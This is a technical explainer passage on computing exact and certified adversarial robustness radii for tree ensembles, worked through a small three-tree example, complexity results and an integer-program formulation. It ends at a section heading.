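# Exact Robustness Bounds for Decision Trees, Random Forests and Gradient-Boosted Trees

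## What is a tree ensemble, and what does a robustness bound guarantee?

A tree ensemble is a classifier that adds up the outputs of many decision trees and uses the total to predict a class. The two main kinds, random forests and gradient-boosted trees, are standard tools for data in tables, such as loan applications or patient records. Like neural networks, they can give a different answer after a small, well-chosen change to the input. For example, a slight change to two of an applicant's figures might turn a refusal into an approval. A robustness bound is a distance, proved for one particular input, within which no change alters the predicted class. An exact bound is the largest such distance.

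### From one tree to a sum of trees

A decision tree routes an input from its root down to a leaf. Each internal node compares one feature with a fixed threshold ("is x1 at most 0.6?") and sends the input left or right depending on the result. Each leaf holds a number, which is the tree's output for every input that ends there. Some trees test a weighted sum of several features instead, but *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) leaves them out because ensembles seldom use them. A tree with a single split and two leaves is a decision stump.

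*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes a random forest as a set of trees that are each trained independently on a random subset of the features and then vote on the output. If every leaf holds +1 or -1, the vote can be computed by adding the trees' values, and the sign of the total gives the majority class. Averaging the values instead of adding them does not change the sign.

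Boosting builds the sum one tree at a time. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, set out the greedy step: given the current total F, find a new tree f so that F + f does better on the training data, add it, and repeat. With a label y of +1 or -1 and the exponential loss, the quantity to minimise for a training example factors neatly:

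$$e^{-y(F(x)+f(x))} = e^{-yF(x)} \cdot e^{-yf(x)}$$

The first factor does not depend on the new tree, so it acts as a weight on each example. The weight is largest for examples that the current total gets badly wrong, so the new tree mainly corrects those errors. Gradient boosting extends this scheme to other loss functions by using the gradient of the loss to fit each new tree.

The training method makes no difference to verification, because random forests and gradient-boosted trees both compute a score by summing the outputs of their trees. With two classes, the sign of the score gives the predicted class. With more, each class has its own sum, and the model predicts the class with the highest. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reduces this to the two-class case by comparing the predicted class with one other class at a time, using the difference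 between their sums as the score, and taking the smallest radius over all the other classes.

Financial firms use these models widely. Gradient boosting accounted for 32% of all AI use cases in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, compared with 10% for transformers, the architecture behind language models. That figure is now dated, as generative AI makes up 56% of the reported systems in the October 2026 edition, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). However, Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that both the respondents and the questions changed between the two editions.

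Tree ensembles are no longer the clear leaders in accuracy on tabular data, but no other kind of model has replaced them. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared model families on 1,815 datasets. The best of three boosted-tree packages (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) came first on 31.6% of them, the best neural network on 33.9%, and TabPFN, a model pretrained on synthetic tables, on 34.5%. TabPFN can handle only fairly small tables, which limited the choice of datasets. *Beyond IID* (2026) found that tree-based and conventional deep learning models still beat pretrained ones on large tables and on tasks where the test data come from hospitals or customers absent from the training data.

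### Leaf boxes and a three-tree example

The conditions on the path from the root to a leaf restrict each feature to an interval. Together these intervals form the leaf box, the set of all inputs that end in that leaf. Chen and colleagues compute the boxes from the top down, starting with the whole space at the root. At a split "feature t at most η", the left child's box is its parent's box with the upper end for feature t lowered to η (if it was higher), and the right child's box is the parent's box with the lower end for feature t raised to η (if it was lower). The intervals exclude their lower end and include their upper end, because an input exactly at the threshold goes left.

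*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) gives an example of a leaf with the box "age under 50, height at least 200". Everyone who fits that description reaches the leaf, whatever their weight.

The running example for all the methods is the following ensemble, which is small enough to check by hand. It has two features, x1 and x2, both between 0 and 1. Tree A splits on x1 at 0.6, then splits the right branch on x1 at 0.9. Tree B is a decision stump. Tree C splits on x2 first, and on x1 only when x2 is above 0.65.

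| Tree | Leaf box | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A | x1 ≤ 0.6 | -1 |
| A | 0.6 < x1 ≤ 0.9 | +1 |
| A | x1 > 0.9 | +3 |
| B | x1 ≤ 0.4 | +2 |
| B | x1 > 0.4 | -1 |
| C | x2 ≤ 0.65 | -2.5 |
| C | x1 ≤ 0.4 and x2 > 0.65 | -2 |
| C | x1 > 0.4 and x2 > 0.65 | -0.5 |

Picking one leaf from each tree gives a leaf combination, and there are 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 of them. Most are impossible. No input can reach A's +3 and B's +2 together, since the first needs x1 above 0.9 and the second needs x1 at most 0.4. Only eight combinations have boxes that all overlap, and these eight overlaps tile the plane. Within each cell the score is constant:

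| | x1 ≤ 0.4 | 0.4 < x1 ≤ 0.6 | 0.6 < x1 ≤ 0.9 | x1 > 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **x2 > 0.65** | -1 + 2 - 2 = **-1** | -1 - 1 - 0.5 = **-2.5** | 1 - 1 - 0.5 = **-0.5** | 3 - 1 - 0.5 = **+1.5** |
| **x2 ≤ 0.65** | -1 + 2 - 2.5 = **-1.5** | -1 - 1 - 2.5 = **-4.5** | 1 - 1 - 2.5 = **-2.5** | 3 - 1 - 2.5 = **-0.5** |

The input to verify is (0.5, 0.5). Its score is -4.5, so it belongs to the negative class. An attacker wants a positive score, which only the top right cell has.

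### How far away is the nearest flip?

That depends on how one measures a change. Four distances are common, and Kantchelian and colleagues treat all of them. The l0 distance is the number of features changed, regardless of how much each changes. The l1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes, the l2 distance is the straight-line distance, and the l-infinity distance is the largest change to any one feature. The distances model different attackers. For example, l0 suits an attacker who can change a few features completely, while l-infinity suits one who can change every feature a little. If all features are 0 or 1, l-infinity is useless, because every change has size 1.

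To reach the positive cell from (0.5, 0.5), x1 has to rise past 0.9 and x2 past 0.65, changes of 0.4 and 0.15. The l-infinity distance is therefore 0.4, the l1 distance 0.55 and the l2 distance about 0.43. The l0 distance is 2, because every cell in the input's row and column of the table is negative, so changing a single feature can't work.

The minimal perturbation r* is the size of the smallest change δ that alters the predicted class:

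$$r^* = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad \text{class}(x+\delta) \neq \text{class}(x)$$

In l-infinity distance, which most of the literature uses, the example has r* = 0.4. A change of exactly 0.4 only brings x1 to 0.9, where tree A still outputs +1, but any larger change is enough to flip the prediction. The radius is meaningful only relative to the scale of the features, so Chen and colleagues rescale every dataset to run from 0 to 1 before comparing radii. Real models can have tiny radii. In a comparison on handwritten digits, Kantchelian and colleagues found that ordinary tree ensembles were the easiest of all the models to fool.

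### Attacks bound r* from above, proofs from below

An attack searches for an altered input that the model puts in a different class. The distance to any such input is an upper bound on r*. For example, the input (0.95, 0.7) scores +1.5 and lies at l-infinity distance 0.45 from (0.5, 0.5), so r* is at most 0.45. Checking this takes one run of the model.

A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is robust. Suppose an attacker crosses one threshold at a time and always takes the step that raises the score most. From a score of -4.5, the best first step is to lower x1 to 0.4, which gives -1.5. Raising x2 then gives -1, and every step from there lowers the score. The attacker therefore stops in the top left corner and misses the positive cell at the other end of the row.

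A verifier instead computes a certified radius, which is a proved lower bound on r*. No change up to this size alters the class. Chen and colleagues report the attack's upper bound, the certified radius and the exact value, each averaged over 500 inputs (or 50 where the computation took very long). The gap between the attack's bound and the exact value varies widely. For boosted trees on a breast cancer dataset, the attack needed changes of 0.221 on average, the exact r* was 0.210, and the certified radius was 0.208. On a web spam dataset, the attack needed 0.027, while the exact value was 0.00076 and the certified radius 0.0005. Someone who had only run the attack would have overestimated the spam filter's robustness about 35-fold, and could not have detected the error from the attack's output.

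### From a yes/no check to a radius

Many verifiers check whether any input within distance ε of x gets a different class from x, rather than computing r* directly. *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (2019) introduces VeriGB, a tool that translates the ensemble and this question into a logical formula. A general-purpose solver then returns either a proof of robustness or a counterexample.

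Binary search uses such checks to estimate the radius r*. In the example, r* lies between 0 and 1, so the first check is at the midpoint, ε = 0.5. The answer is yes, so r* is at most 0.5. The answer is no at 0.25 and 0.375, and yes at 0.4375, so after four checks r* lies between 0.375 and 0.4375. Each further check halves the gap. After ten checks in total, the number of steps Chen and colleagues use in their experiments, the gap is below 0.001. A counterexample can speed up the search, because its distance from x may be well below the ε being checked.

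Faster checks sometimes return "unknown". The search must then treat that answer as a yes and try a smaller radius. The largest radius with a definite no is still a valid certified radius, but the upper end of the interval is no longer a guaranteed upper bound on r*, which may be far larger.

### Sound, complete and anytime

A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input whose prediction an attacker can flip. It is complete if, given enough time, it also certifies every robust input. Soundness is essential. Completeness takes a lot of computation because the exact problem is NP-complete for tree ensembles, so many practical methods give it up.

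A crude check that is sound but not complete adds up each tree's largest output among the leaves that some input within distance ε can reach. No input in range can score more than this total, so a negative total proves robustness. Andriushchenko and Hein build their bound for boosted trees on this observation. At ε = 0.1 in the example, the largest reachable outputs are -1, +2 and -2.5, which total -1.5, so the check certifies the input. At ε = 0.2 they are +1, +2 and -0.5, which total +2.5, so the check returns "unknown". The input is still safe at that radius, because the highest score of any input within 0.2 is -0.5. The total is too high because it combines A's +1, which needs x1 above 0.6, with B's +2, which needs x1 at most 0.4. The check therefore certifies a radius of only 0.1, while the true radius is 0.4.

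If an upper bound on the score within a fixed distance is below zero, then that distance is a lower bound on r*.

A user can stop an anytime algorithm at any moment and still get a valid bound. At ε = 0.2, such an algorithm might start with the crude upper bound of +2.5 and lower it as it rules out impossible leaf combinations. It does not have to reach -0.5, because any negative upper bound proves that no attack exists at this ε. The method of Chen and colleagues tightens the upper bound on the score this way. The algorithm of Devos and colleagues also produces a rising lower bound on the highest score, taken from concrete inputs it has found. If this lower bound rises above zero, the input that produced it is an attack.

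A proof of robustness may not account for rounding errors. Urban and Miné point out that verification tools are often sound only for exact arithmetic on real numbers, whereas computers round. In a tree ensemble, the vulnerable step is the final addition, where a total very close to zero could round to the wrong sign.

### From one input to a test set

A certified radius guarantees that the predicted class stays the same within that radius, whether or not the class is correct. A model that gives every input the same class has an unlimited radius everywhere but is useless. A whole model is therefore usually summarized by its robust test error at radius ε, which is the share of test inputs that the model misclassifies or that a change of size at most ε can make it misclassify. Andriushchenko and Hein formally define the minimal change as the smallest one that leads to a wrong class, so an input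 that is already misclassified needs a change of size zero and counts as an error at every radius.

Attacks and proofs also bound the robust test error, but here the attack gives the lower bound and the proof gives the upper bound. If a model misclassifies 5 of 100 test inputs, an attack flips another 10, and a sound verifier certifies 75 of the other 85, then the robust test error is between 15% and 25%, with 10 inputs undecided. Some papers instead report verified accuracy, which is 100% minus the upper bound, or 75% in this example. Verified accuracy can be low because the model is fragile or because the verifier is weak, and finding out which takes a better attack or a better verifier.

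## When can the exact bound be computed quickly, and when is it hard?

The computing time depends mostly on how many features each tree tests. For a single tree of any size, one pass through its nodes gives r*. For a sum of trees, even thousands of them, the bound is also quick to compute if each tree tests only one feature and the attacker's changes are bounded in the l-infinity norm. When the trees in a sum test two or more features each, the problem is NP-complete, though it stays manageable with very few trees or very few features.

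### A single tree

To flip a single tree, an attacker has to move the input into the box of a leaf with a different class. Suppose the interval for feature t in that box runs from l (excluded) to r (included). The change that feature t needs is

$$g_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } l < x_t \le r \\ x_t - r & \text{if } x_t > r \\ l - x_t & \text{if } x_t \le l \end{cases}$$

The l-infinity distance to the box is the largest of these gaps, and r* is the smallest distance over all leaves that predict another class. For a tree with n leaves and data with d features, writing out every box and measuring its distance takes O(nd) time.

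Chen and colleagues also give a traversal that takes only O(n) time. It starts at the root and tracks p, the largest gap so far. Each split narrows one feature's interval, so only that feature's gap can grow, and a single comparison updates p. At a leaf, p is the distance to the leaf's box.

For tree A and the input (0.5, 0.5), the left branch leads to the input's own leaf, which doesn't count because it has the same class. The right branch requires x1 above 0.6, so p becomes 0.1. The leaf with output +1 requires no further change, so its distance is 0.1. The leaf with output +3 requires x1 above 0.9, so its distance is 0.4. The smaller distance is r* for tree A alone, which is 0.1.

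The printed pseudocode for this traversal mistakenly starts the running minimum at 0. Since no distance is below 0, it would return r* = 0 for every input. The minimum has to start at infinity, which also gives the right answer for tree C. That tree's outputs are all negative, so no change to the input flips its prediction and its radius is infinite.

Tree B also flips at a distance of 0.1, when x1 falls to 0.4. But the whole ensemble keeps its prediction for changes of up to 0.4. Tree A flips when x1 rises and tree B when x1 falls, so no input within 0.4 flips both, and neither tree alone can outweigh the rest.

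Single-tree radii give limited information about an ensemble's robustness. If every tree agrees with the ensemble on the input, as here, the smallest single-tree radius is a valid lower bound on r*, because the total can't become positive unless at least one tree does. If the trees disagree, this bound may not hold. For example, suppose one tree always outputs +2 and a tiny change to the input moves another from -3 to -1. The score goes from -1 to +1, although neither tree changes sign.

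### Many stumps, one feature at a time

Exact verification under l-infinity changes is fast for ensembles of any number of decision stumps. Andriushchenko and Hein proved this by splitting the problem by feature.

Let F be the sum of T stumps, let y be the input's label (+1 or -1), and let S_k be the set of stumps that test feature k. The input is robust at radius ε if yF stays positive for every allowed change, so the verifier needs the minimum of yF. Let h_k(δ_k) be the part of yF that comes from the stumps in S_k when feature k changes by δ_k. Then yF is the sum of these parts, and

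$$\min_{|\delta_1|,\dots,|\delta_d| \le \epsilon} \big(h_1(\delta_1)+\dots+h_d(\delta_d)\big) = \min_{|\delta_1| \le \epsilon} h_1(\delta_1)+\dots+\min_{|\delta_d| \le \epsilon} h_d(\delta_d)$$

Under an l-infinity limit, the attacker can push every part to its minimum at the same time, because each part depends on the change to only one feature and each feature has its own limit. The minimum of the sum therefore equals the sum of the minima. In general it can be larger, because the terms may need conflicting inputs. Under l1 or l2 distance, the features share one limit, and choosing which thresholds to cross becomes a knapsack problem.

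This leaves a one-dimensional problem for each feature. As feature k moves from x_k - ε to x_k + ε, h_k changes only at the thresholds of the stumps in S_k. The algorithm sorts these thresholds, updates a running total at each one in order, and records the lowest total. Sorting is the slowest step, so the running time for the whole ensemble is O(T log T).

The running example needs one alteration to fit. Remove the lower split of tree C, so that C outputs -2.5 if x2 is at most 0.65 and -0.5 otherwise. Tree A has two splits, but both test x1, so it is equivalent to two stumps added together. The input (0.5, 0.5) still has a score of -4.5, and minimising yF for a negative input means maximising the score. At ε = 0.2, the sum of A and B takes three values over the reachable range of x1:

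| x1 | A + B |
|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.4 | -1 + 2 = **+1** |
| above 0.4, up to 0.6 | -1 - 1 = **-2** |
| above 0.6, up to 0.7 | 1 - 1 = **0** |

The attacker can get at most +1 from x1 and at most -0.5 from x2, so the highest reachable score is exactly +0.5, which the input (0.35, 0.7) attains. The crude check from the previous section gives +2.5.

Andriushchenko and Hein also compute r* itself. The minimum of yF can change only when ε passes the distance from the input to some threshold, so at most T radii, plus zero, need checking. Checking them in ascending order takes O(T² log T) time. A binary search over the sorted list would need only about log T checks, since the minimum never rises as the radius grows. In the altered example, the candidates are 0.1, 0.15 and 0.4, and the score first turns positive just past 0.15.

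The same list of candidates works for any tree ensemble under l-infinity distance, because the distance to a box is always the distance from some feature's value to some threshold. Binary search over this list with a complete yes/no check can therefore find r* exactly, whereas repeatedly halving an interval only approximates it.

Restoring tree C to its original form raises r* from 0.15 to 0.4. The lower split, which tests x1 after x2, gives -2 in the top left corner, where the stump gives -0.5, so the nearer attack no longer works. Tree C's output now depends on both features jointly, so the sum can no longer be separated into one term per feature.

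### Why the general problem is NP-complete

Kantchelian and colleagues prove hardness by translating 3-SAT into a tree ensemble. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. The formula is a list of clauses that must all hold, and each clause joins three variables or negated variables with "or".

A formula with m clauses is turned into m trees, one per clause. Feature i stands for variable i, which counts as true if x_i is above 0.5. Each tree tests the three variables of its clause in turn. The clause is false on exactly one path, whose leaf outputs -m. Every other leaf outputs +1.

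Take this formula with three variables and three clauses:

$$(u \lor v \lor w) \land (\lnot u \lor v \lor \lnot w) \land (u \lor \lnot v \lor \lnot w)$$

The first tree outputs -3 only when u, v and w are all false. The second does so only when u and w are true and v is false, and the third only when u is false and the other two are true. Four of the eight assignments give these scores:

| u, v, w | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Score |
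|---|---|---|---|---|
| false, false, false | -3 | +1 | +1 | **-1** |
| true, false, true | +1 | -3 | +1 | **-1** |
| false, true, true | +1 | +1 | -3 | **-1** |
| true, false, false | +1 | +1 | +1 | **+3** |

In general, an assignment that satisfies the formula scores m, and one that violates any clause scores at most -m + (m - 1) = -1. The ensemble can therefore output a positive score exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast method for deciding whether it can would also decide 3-SAT. Anyone can check a proposed attack by running the model once, so the problem is also in NP and therefore NP-complete.

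Distance plays no part in this argument: merely finding an input with a positive score is hard. A small radius doesn't help either. Place the starting input at 0.5 in every feature, so that all variables are false. Any ε above zero then lets the attacker set each variable to true or false at will. (If the all-false assignment happens to satisfy the formula, there is nothing left to decide.)

Each tree in this construction has only three splits and four leaves, and even two splits are enough to make the problem hard. MAX-2-SAT, another NP-complete problem, is the problem of deciding whether at least q of a set of two-variable clauses can be satisfied together. If each tree outputs 1 when its clause holds and 0 when it doesn't, and we add a constant of 0.5 - q, the score is positive exactly when at least q clauses hold. So l-infinity verification goes from easy to hard when trees test two features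 instead of one.

NP-completeness means that no polynomial-time algorithm handles every tree ensemble unless P = NP, but it does not by itself imply exponential running time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a separate assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time, and faster algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. Lance Fortnow explains OpenAI's algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents the other. Neither algorithm runs in polynomial time, and P versus NP remains open, as NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* noted in November 2026.

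### Finding an attack and proving that none exists

An algorithm that can decide whether an attack exists within ε can also certify robustness, but the two answers need different evidence. One altered input is enough to prove that an attack exists, while a proof of robustness has to rule out every leaf combination with a positive score. Nobody knows how to make such a proof short for all ensembles.

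Problems of this kind belong to the class coNP. If every robust input had a short, quickly checkable proof of robustness, NP and coNP would be the same class, which most complexity theorists think unlikely. Much of the literature calls exact verification "NP-complete", which is slightly imprecise because deciding whether an attack exists is NP-complete, while proving that none does is coNP-complete.

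In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) find the same division in two problems about explaining a prediction when features are 0 or 1. The first is to decide whether changing at most k features can flip the prediction, which is the same as deciding whether r* is at most k in l0 distance. The second is to decide whether the prediction stays the same when some features are fixed and the rest vary freely. For tree ensembles, the first is NP-complete and the second is coNP-complete. Both can be solved in polynomial time for a single tree, so the difficulty comes from combining trees, and both remain hard even when every tree has constant size.

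### A graph of overlapping boxes

An attacker can choose from infinitely many inputs, but the score depends only on which leaves the chosen input reaches. Chen and colleagues turn the search over leaf combinations into a graph problem. The graph has one vertex for each leaf whose box comes within ε of the original input, and an edge between two leaves if their boxes overlap. Boxes from the same tree never overlap, so every edge joins leaves from different trees.

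A leaf combination is possible only if all its boxes share a point. The edges show only which pairs of boxes overlap, but that is enough, because axis-parallel boxes that all overlap in pairs also share a common point. This isn't true of most shapes. For example, any two sides of a triangle meet at a corner, but no point lies on all three.

The proof starts with a single feature, where each box is an interval. Let R be the smallest upper end among the intervals. Every other interval overlaps the one that ends at R, so it begins below R. It also ends at R or later, since R is the smallest upper end. Every interval in the collection therefore contains R.

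With d features, this argument applies to each feature separately and gives one value per feature, R_1 to R_d. A box restricts each feature independently, so the point (R_1, ..., R_d) lies in all the boxes.

The attacker's range, the set of inputs within l-infinity distance ε of x, is also a box. Its intervals include their lower ends, but the argument still works if "below R" becomes "at or below R" for those intervals. Adding the range to the collection ensures that the common point lies within ε of x.

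A clique is a set of vertices in which every two are joined by an edge. The possible leaf combinations are the cliques with one leaf from each tree. The input can be attacked exactly when one of these cliques has a positive sum. This equivalence fails for trees that split on weighted sums of features, because their leaf regions have slanted sides and can overlap pairwise without all sharing a point.

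With no limit on distance, the running example has 8 vertices, 15 edges and 8 cliques of three leaves, which match the eight cells of the table in the previous section. At ε = 0.2, the +3 leaf of tree A drops out because its box is 0.4 away, leaving six cliques. Their scores range from -4.5 to -0.5, so the input is robust at that radius. The combination that the crude check wrongly counted (A's +1, B's +2 and C's -0.5) is not a clique, because B's box overlaps neither of the other two. Once ε exceeds 0.4, A's +3 leaf enters the graph and forms a clique with B's -1 and C's -0.5, and this clique is the attack, with a sum of +1.5.

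### How the cost grows with trees and features

General-purpose clique algorithms can take time exponential in the number of vertices. The structure of this graph allows two better bounds. For K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, Chen and colleagues show that exact verification takes

$$\min\{O(n^K),\; O((2Kn)^d)\}$$

The first bound comes from trying every leaf combination. There are n choices for each of K trees, so at most n^K combinations.

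The second bound uses geometry. Chen and colleagues take it from a known theorem, which limits the number of maximal cliques among m boxes in d dimensions to O((2m)^d), and set m = Kn. The proof above gives a more elementary route. In each feature, the common point of a clique sits at an upper end, either of one of the Kn leaf boxes or of the attacker's range. That leaves at most Kn + 1 values per feature and (Kn + 1)^d points in total, which is no more than (2Kn)^d. A verifier could run the model on each of these points and look for a positive score. (Both bounds leave out the modest cost of handling each combination or point.)

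Counting thresholds makes the second bound more realistic. A tree with n leaves has n - 1 splits, so the whole ensemble has at most K(n - 1) thresholds, spread over d features. If feature t has s_t different thresholds, they cut it into s_t + 1 intervals, and the input space into a grid of

$$\prod_{t=1}^{d}(s_t+1) \;\le\; \left(\frac{K(n-1)}{d}+1\right)^d$$

cells. The score is constant within each cell. In the running example, x1 has three thresholds and x2 has one, which gives 4 × 2 = 8 cells. The general bounds are much looser: n^K is 27 and (2Kn)^d is 324.

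If the number of trees is fixed, the first bound is polynomial in the size of the trees, whatever the number of features. Chen and colleagues' ordinary boosted model for breast cancer data has four trees of depth 6, each with at most 64 leaves, so there are at most 17 million combinations of leaves, few enough for a computer to check. If the number of features is fixed, the second bound is polynomial in the number of trees, which suits a model with hundreds of trees and two or three features. Neither bound is polynomial for the instances produced by the reduction from 3-SAT, because the number of trees grows with the number of clauses and the number of features grows with the number of variables.

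A problem with more than two classes requires more computation. Comparing two classes involves the K trees of each, so the graph contains 2K trees and the first bound becomes n^(2K).

### The deepest point among weighted boxes

The weighted maximum depth problem from computational geometry is closely related and allows a smaller exponent. Given N weighted boxes, the task is to find a point that maximizes the total weight of the boxes containing it. Gavenčiak's slides, also titled *Klee's Measure Problem Made Easy*, list it beside Klee's measure problem, which is to compute the volume that a set of boxes covers.

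Verification fits this form directly. The boxes are the leaf boxes, cut down to the attacker's range, and the weights are the leaf outputs. Every input lies in exactly one leaf box per tree, so the total weight at a point is its score. Negative outputs are not a problem, because adding a large enough constant to all leaves of a tree makes them positive and shifts every score equally.

Chan's *Klee's Measure Problem Made Easy* solves the volume problem in O(N^(d/2)) time for any fixed d of at least 3. *A (slightly) faster algorithm for Klee's measure problem* had already solved the unweighted depth problem in slightly less time than that, and the weighted version has the same exponent, d/2, according to *Combinatorial Designs Meet Hypercliques* (2023). For tree ensembles, N is Kn, so the exponent in the second bound drops from d to d/2.

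The saving can be large. With four features and 50 trees of 16 leaves each, there are up to 16^50, or about 10^60, leaf combinations to try. The bound (2Kn)^d gives 6.6 trillion, the grid has at most 1.3 billion cells, and N^(d/2) is 640,000, before constant factors. But these factors grow with d, and the formula assumes a small, fixed number of features. Halving the exponent makes no practical difference for images with hundreds of pixels.

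### Could the exponent stop growing?

In all of these bounds, the input size is raised to a power that depends on K or d. With 10 trees of 100 leaves, n^K is 10^20, while an algorithm that took 2^K · n² steps would need only about 10 million. In parameterized complexity theory, a problem is fixed-parameter tractable in K if some algorithm's running time is at most a factor that depends only on K, multiplied by a constant power of the input size.

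For tree ensembles, such a fixed-parameter algorithm probably doesn't exist. Bassan and colleagues show that their explanation problems are W[1]-hard or coW[1]-hard in the number of trees. A fixed-parameter algorithm for these problems would therefore yield one for many others, including finding a clique of k vertices in an arbitrary graph, for which decades of search have produced none. Still, a small number of trees helps more than a small number of other models would, since the same problems are already hard for a vote between two linear classifiers.

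Limiting the attacker to k features has a similar effect, because a verifier can try every choice of k features and every cell of the grid within them, which takes polynomial time for a fixed k. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) shows that the corresponding problem for majority-voting trees is W[1]-hard in k, even when every tree has constant size, so here too the exponent very likely has to grow with k.

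It is now less clear how fast the exponent has to grow. The standard argument that a k-clique search needs an exponent proportional to k assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as did the argument in *Combinatorial Designs Meet Hypercliques* that the exponent for deepest-point problems must grow in proportion to d. Both arguments have lost that support but, as Computational Complexity points out, this doesn't make their conclusions false.

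None of the bounds is useful in practice for the larger models. Chen and colleagues' boosted model for HIGGS, a particle physics dataset, has 300 trees of depth 8 and 28 features. With up to 256 leaves per tree, n^K is about 10^722 and (2Kn)^d is about 10^145. A small ε removes many leaves from the graph, but even two reachable leaves per tree would leave 2^300 combinations before checking which boxes overlap.

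These are worst-case figures, though, and the ensembles in the hardness proof are artificial. Kantchelian and colleagues noted after their proof that the ensembles ordinary training produces may be easy to attack in practice. They then wrote an exact algorithm, an integer program, to find out.

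## How does an integer program find the smallest change that flips a prediction?

An integer program minimises a linear objective subject to linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. If other variables may be fractional, it is a mixed-integer program. Kantchelian and colleagues write the search for r* in this form and solve it with Gurobi, a commercial general-purpose solver. Gurobi has no special handling for trees, so the constraints must describe the trees completely.

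### One variable per threshold, one per leaf

Only the altered input's position relative to the thresholds matters, so the program has a binary variable for each distinct threshold instead of variables for the input's feature values. Each variable is 1 if the altered feature is at or below the threshold and 0 if it is above. Trees that test the same feature at the same threshold share a variable. The running example has five splits but four distinct thresholds, because trees B and C both test x1 at 0.4. The variables are p₀.₄, p₀.₆ and p₀.₉ for the thresholds on x1, and q for the threshold 0.65 on x2.

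Each leaf gets a continuous variable between 0 and 1, which ends up at 1 if the altered input reaches the leaf and at 0 otherwise. The variables a₁, a₂ and a₃ represent tree A's leaves with outputs -1, +1 and +3. Tree B has b₁ for +2 and b₂ for -1, and tree C has c₁, c₂ and c₃ for -2.5, -2 and -0.5. For l-infinity distance, one more continuous variable, r, represents the size of the change.

### The constraints

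An input with x1 at most 0.4 also has x1 at most 0.6, so p₀.₄ = 1 must imply p₀.₆ = 1. The program enforces this by ordering each feature's variables, which for x1 gives p₀.₄ ≤ p₀.₆ ≤ p₀.₉. In the example, the valid settings correspond to the eight cells of the score table.

The next constraints tie the leaves to the splits. In each tree, the leaf variables sum to 1. At the root, the leaves on the left sum to the root's threshold variable p, and those on the right sum to 1 - p. Splits further down get inequalities instead:

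$$\text{sum of left leaves} \;\le\; p \;\le\; 1 - \text{sum of right leaves}$$

An equality would be wrong there, because the input may never reach the split. At x1 = 0.5, for example, p₀.₉ is 1, but the input has already gone to tree A's -1 leaf, so the variables for both leaves under the 0.9 split must be 0.

The last constraint makes the prediction wrong. Each leaf variable is multiplied by its leaf's output, and the total must be at least zero. The whole program for the input (0.5, 0.5) is:

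$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & r \\
\text{subject to}\quad & 0.4 + 0.1\,p_{0.4} - 0.1\,p_{0.6} - 0.3\,p_{0.9} \le r && \text{(change to x1)}\\
& 0.15 - 0.15\,q \le r && \text{(change to x2)}\\
& p_{0.4} \le p_{0.6} \le p_{0.9} && \text{(order)}\\
& a_1+a_2+a_3 = 1,\quad a_1 = p_{0.6} = 1-(a_2+a_3),\quad a_2 \le p_{0.9} \le 1-a_3 && \text{(tree A)}\\
& b_1+b_2 = 1,\quad b_1 = p_{0.4} = 1-b_2 && \text{(tree B)}\\
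& c_1+c_2+c_3 = 1,\quad c_1 = q = 1-(c_2+c_3),\quad c_2 \le p_{0.4} \le 1-c_3 && \text{(tree C)}\\
& -a_1+a_2+3a_3+2b_1-b_2-2.5c_1-2c_2-0.5c_3 \ge 0 && \text{(wrong class)}\\
& p_{0.4},\,p_{0.6},\,p_{0.9},\,q \in \{0,1\},\quad \text{all leaf variables between 0 and 1}
\end{aligned}
$$

The only solution that meets every constraint has all four threshold variables at 0. It corresponds to the top right cell, where a₃, b₂ and c₃ are 1 and the score is +1.5. The smallest possible r in that cell is 0.4.

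### Turning each distance into an objective

Within an interval, the closest value to a feature's original value is the original value itself if it lies in the interval, and otherwise the nearer end. Each interval is therefore a fixed distance from the original value, and the program only needs coefficients that reproduce these distances. For x1, the distance to the interval above 0.9 is 0.4. Setting p₀.₉ to 1 moves x1 into the interval from 0.6 to 0.9, where the distance is 0.1, so the coefficient of p₀.₉ is -0.3. Setting p₀.₆ to 1 as well reduces the distance to 0, so its coefficient is -0.1. Setting p₀.₄ to 1 too raises the distance to 0.1 again, so its coefficient is +0.1.

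The other distances use the same method with different costs, which add up over the features:

| Distance | Objective for the example | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| l0 | 2 + p₀.₄ - p₀.₆ - q | 2 |
| l1 | 0.55 + 0.1p₀.₄ - 0.1p₀.₆ - 0.3p₀.₉ - 0.15q | 0.55 |
| l2, squared | 0.1825 + 0.01p₀.₄ - 0.01p₀.₆ - 0.15p₀.₉ - 0.0225q | 0.1825 |
| l-infinity | r | 0.4 |

For l2, the program minimises the squared distance, which gives the same input as minimising the distance itself and keeps the objective linear. The l-infinity distance is the largest change in any single feature, so the program requires a variable r to be at least as large as the change in each feature, and minimises r.

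### Why the leaf variables can stay continuous

Once the threshold variables are 0 or 1, the constraints determine the leaf variables. At each split on the way down from the root, p = 1 forces the leaves on the right to sum to 0, and p = 0 does the same to the leaves on the left. Only one leaf per tree can then be nonzero, and since the leaves of a tree sum to 1, that leaf must equal 1.

Declaring the leaf variables binary would therefore not change the answer, but it would slow the search by giving the solver more variables to branch on. Kantchelian and colleagues leave the leaf variables continuous for this reason.

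### Why open interval ends need a guard value

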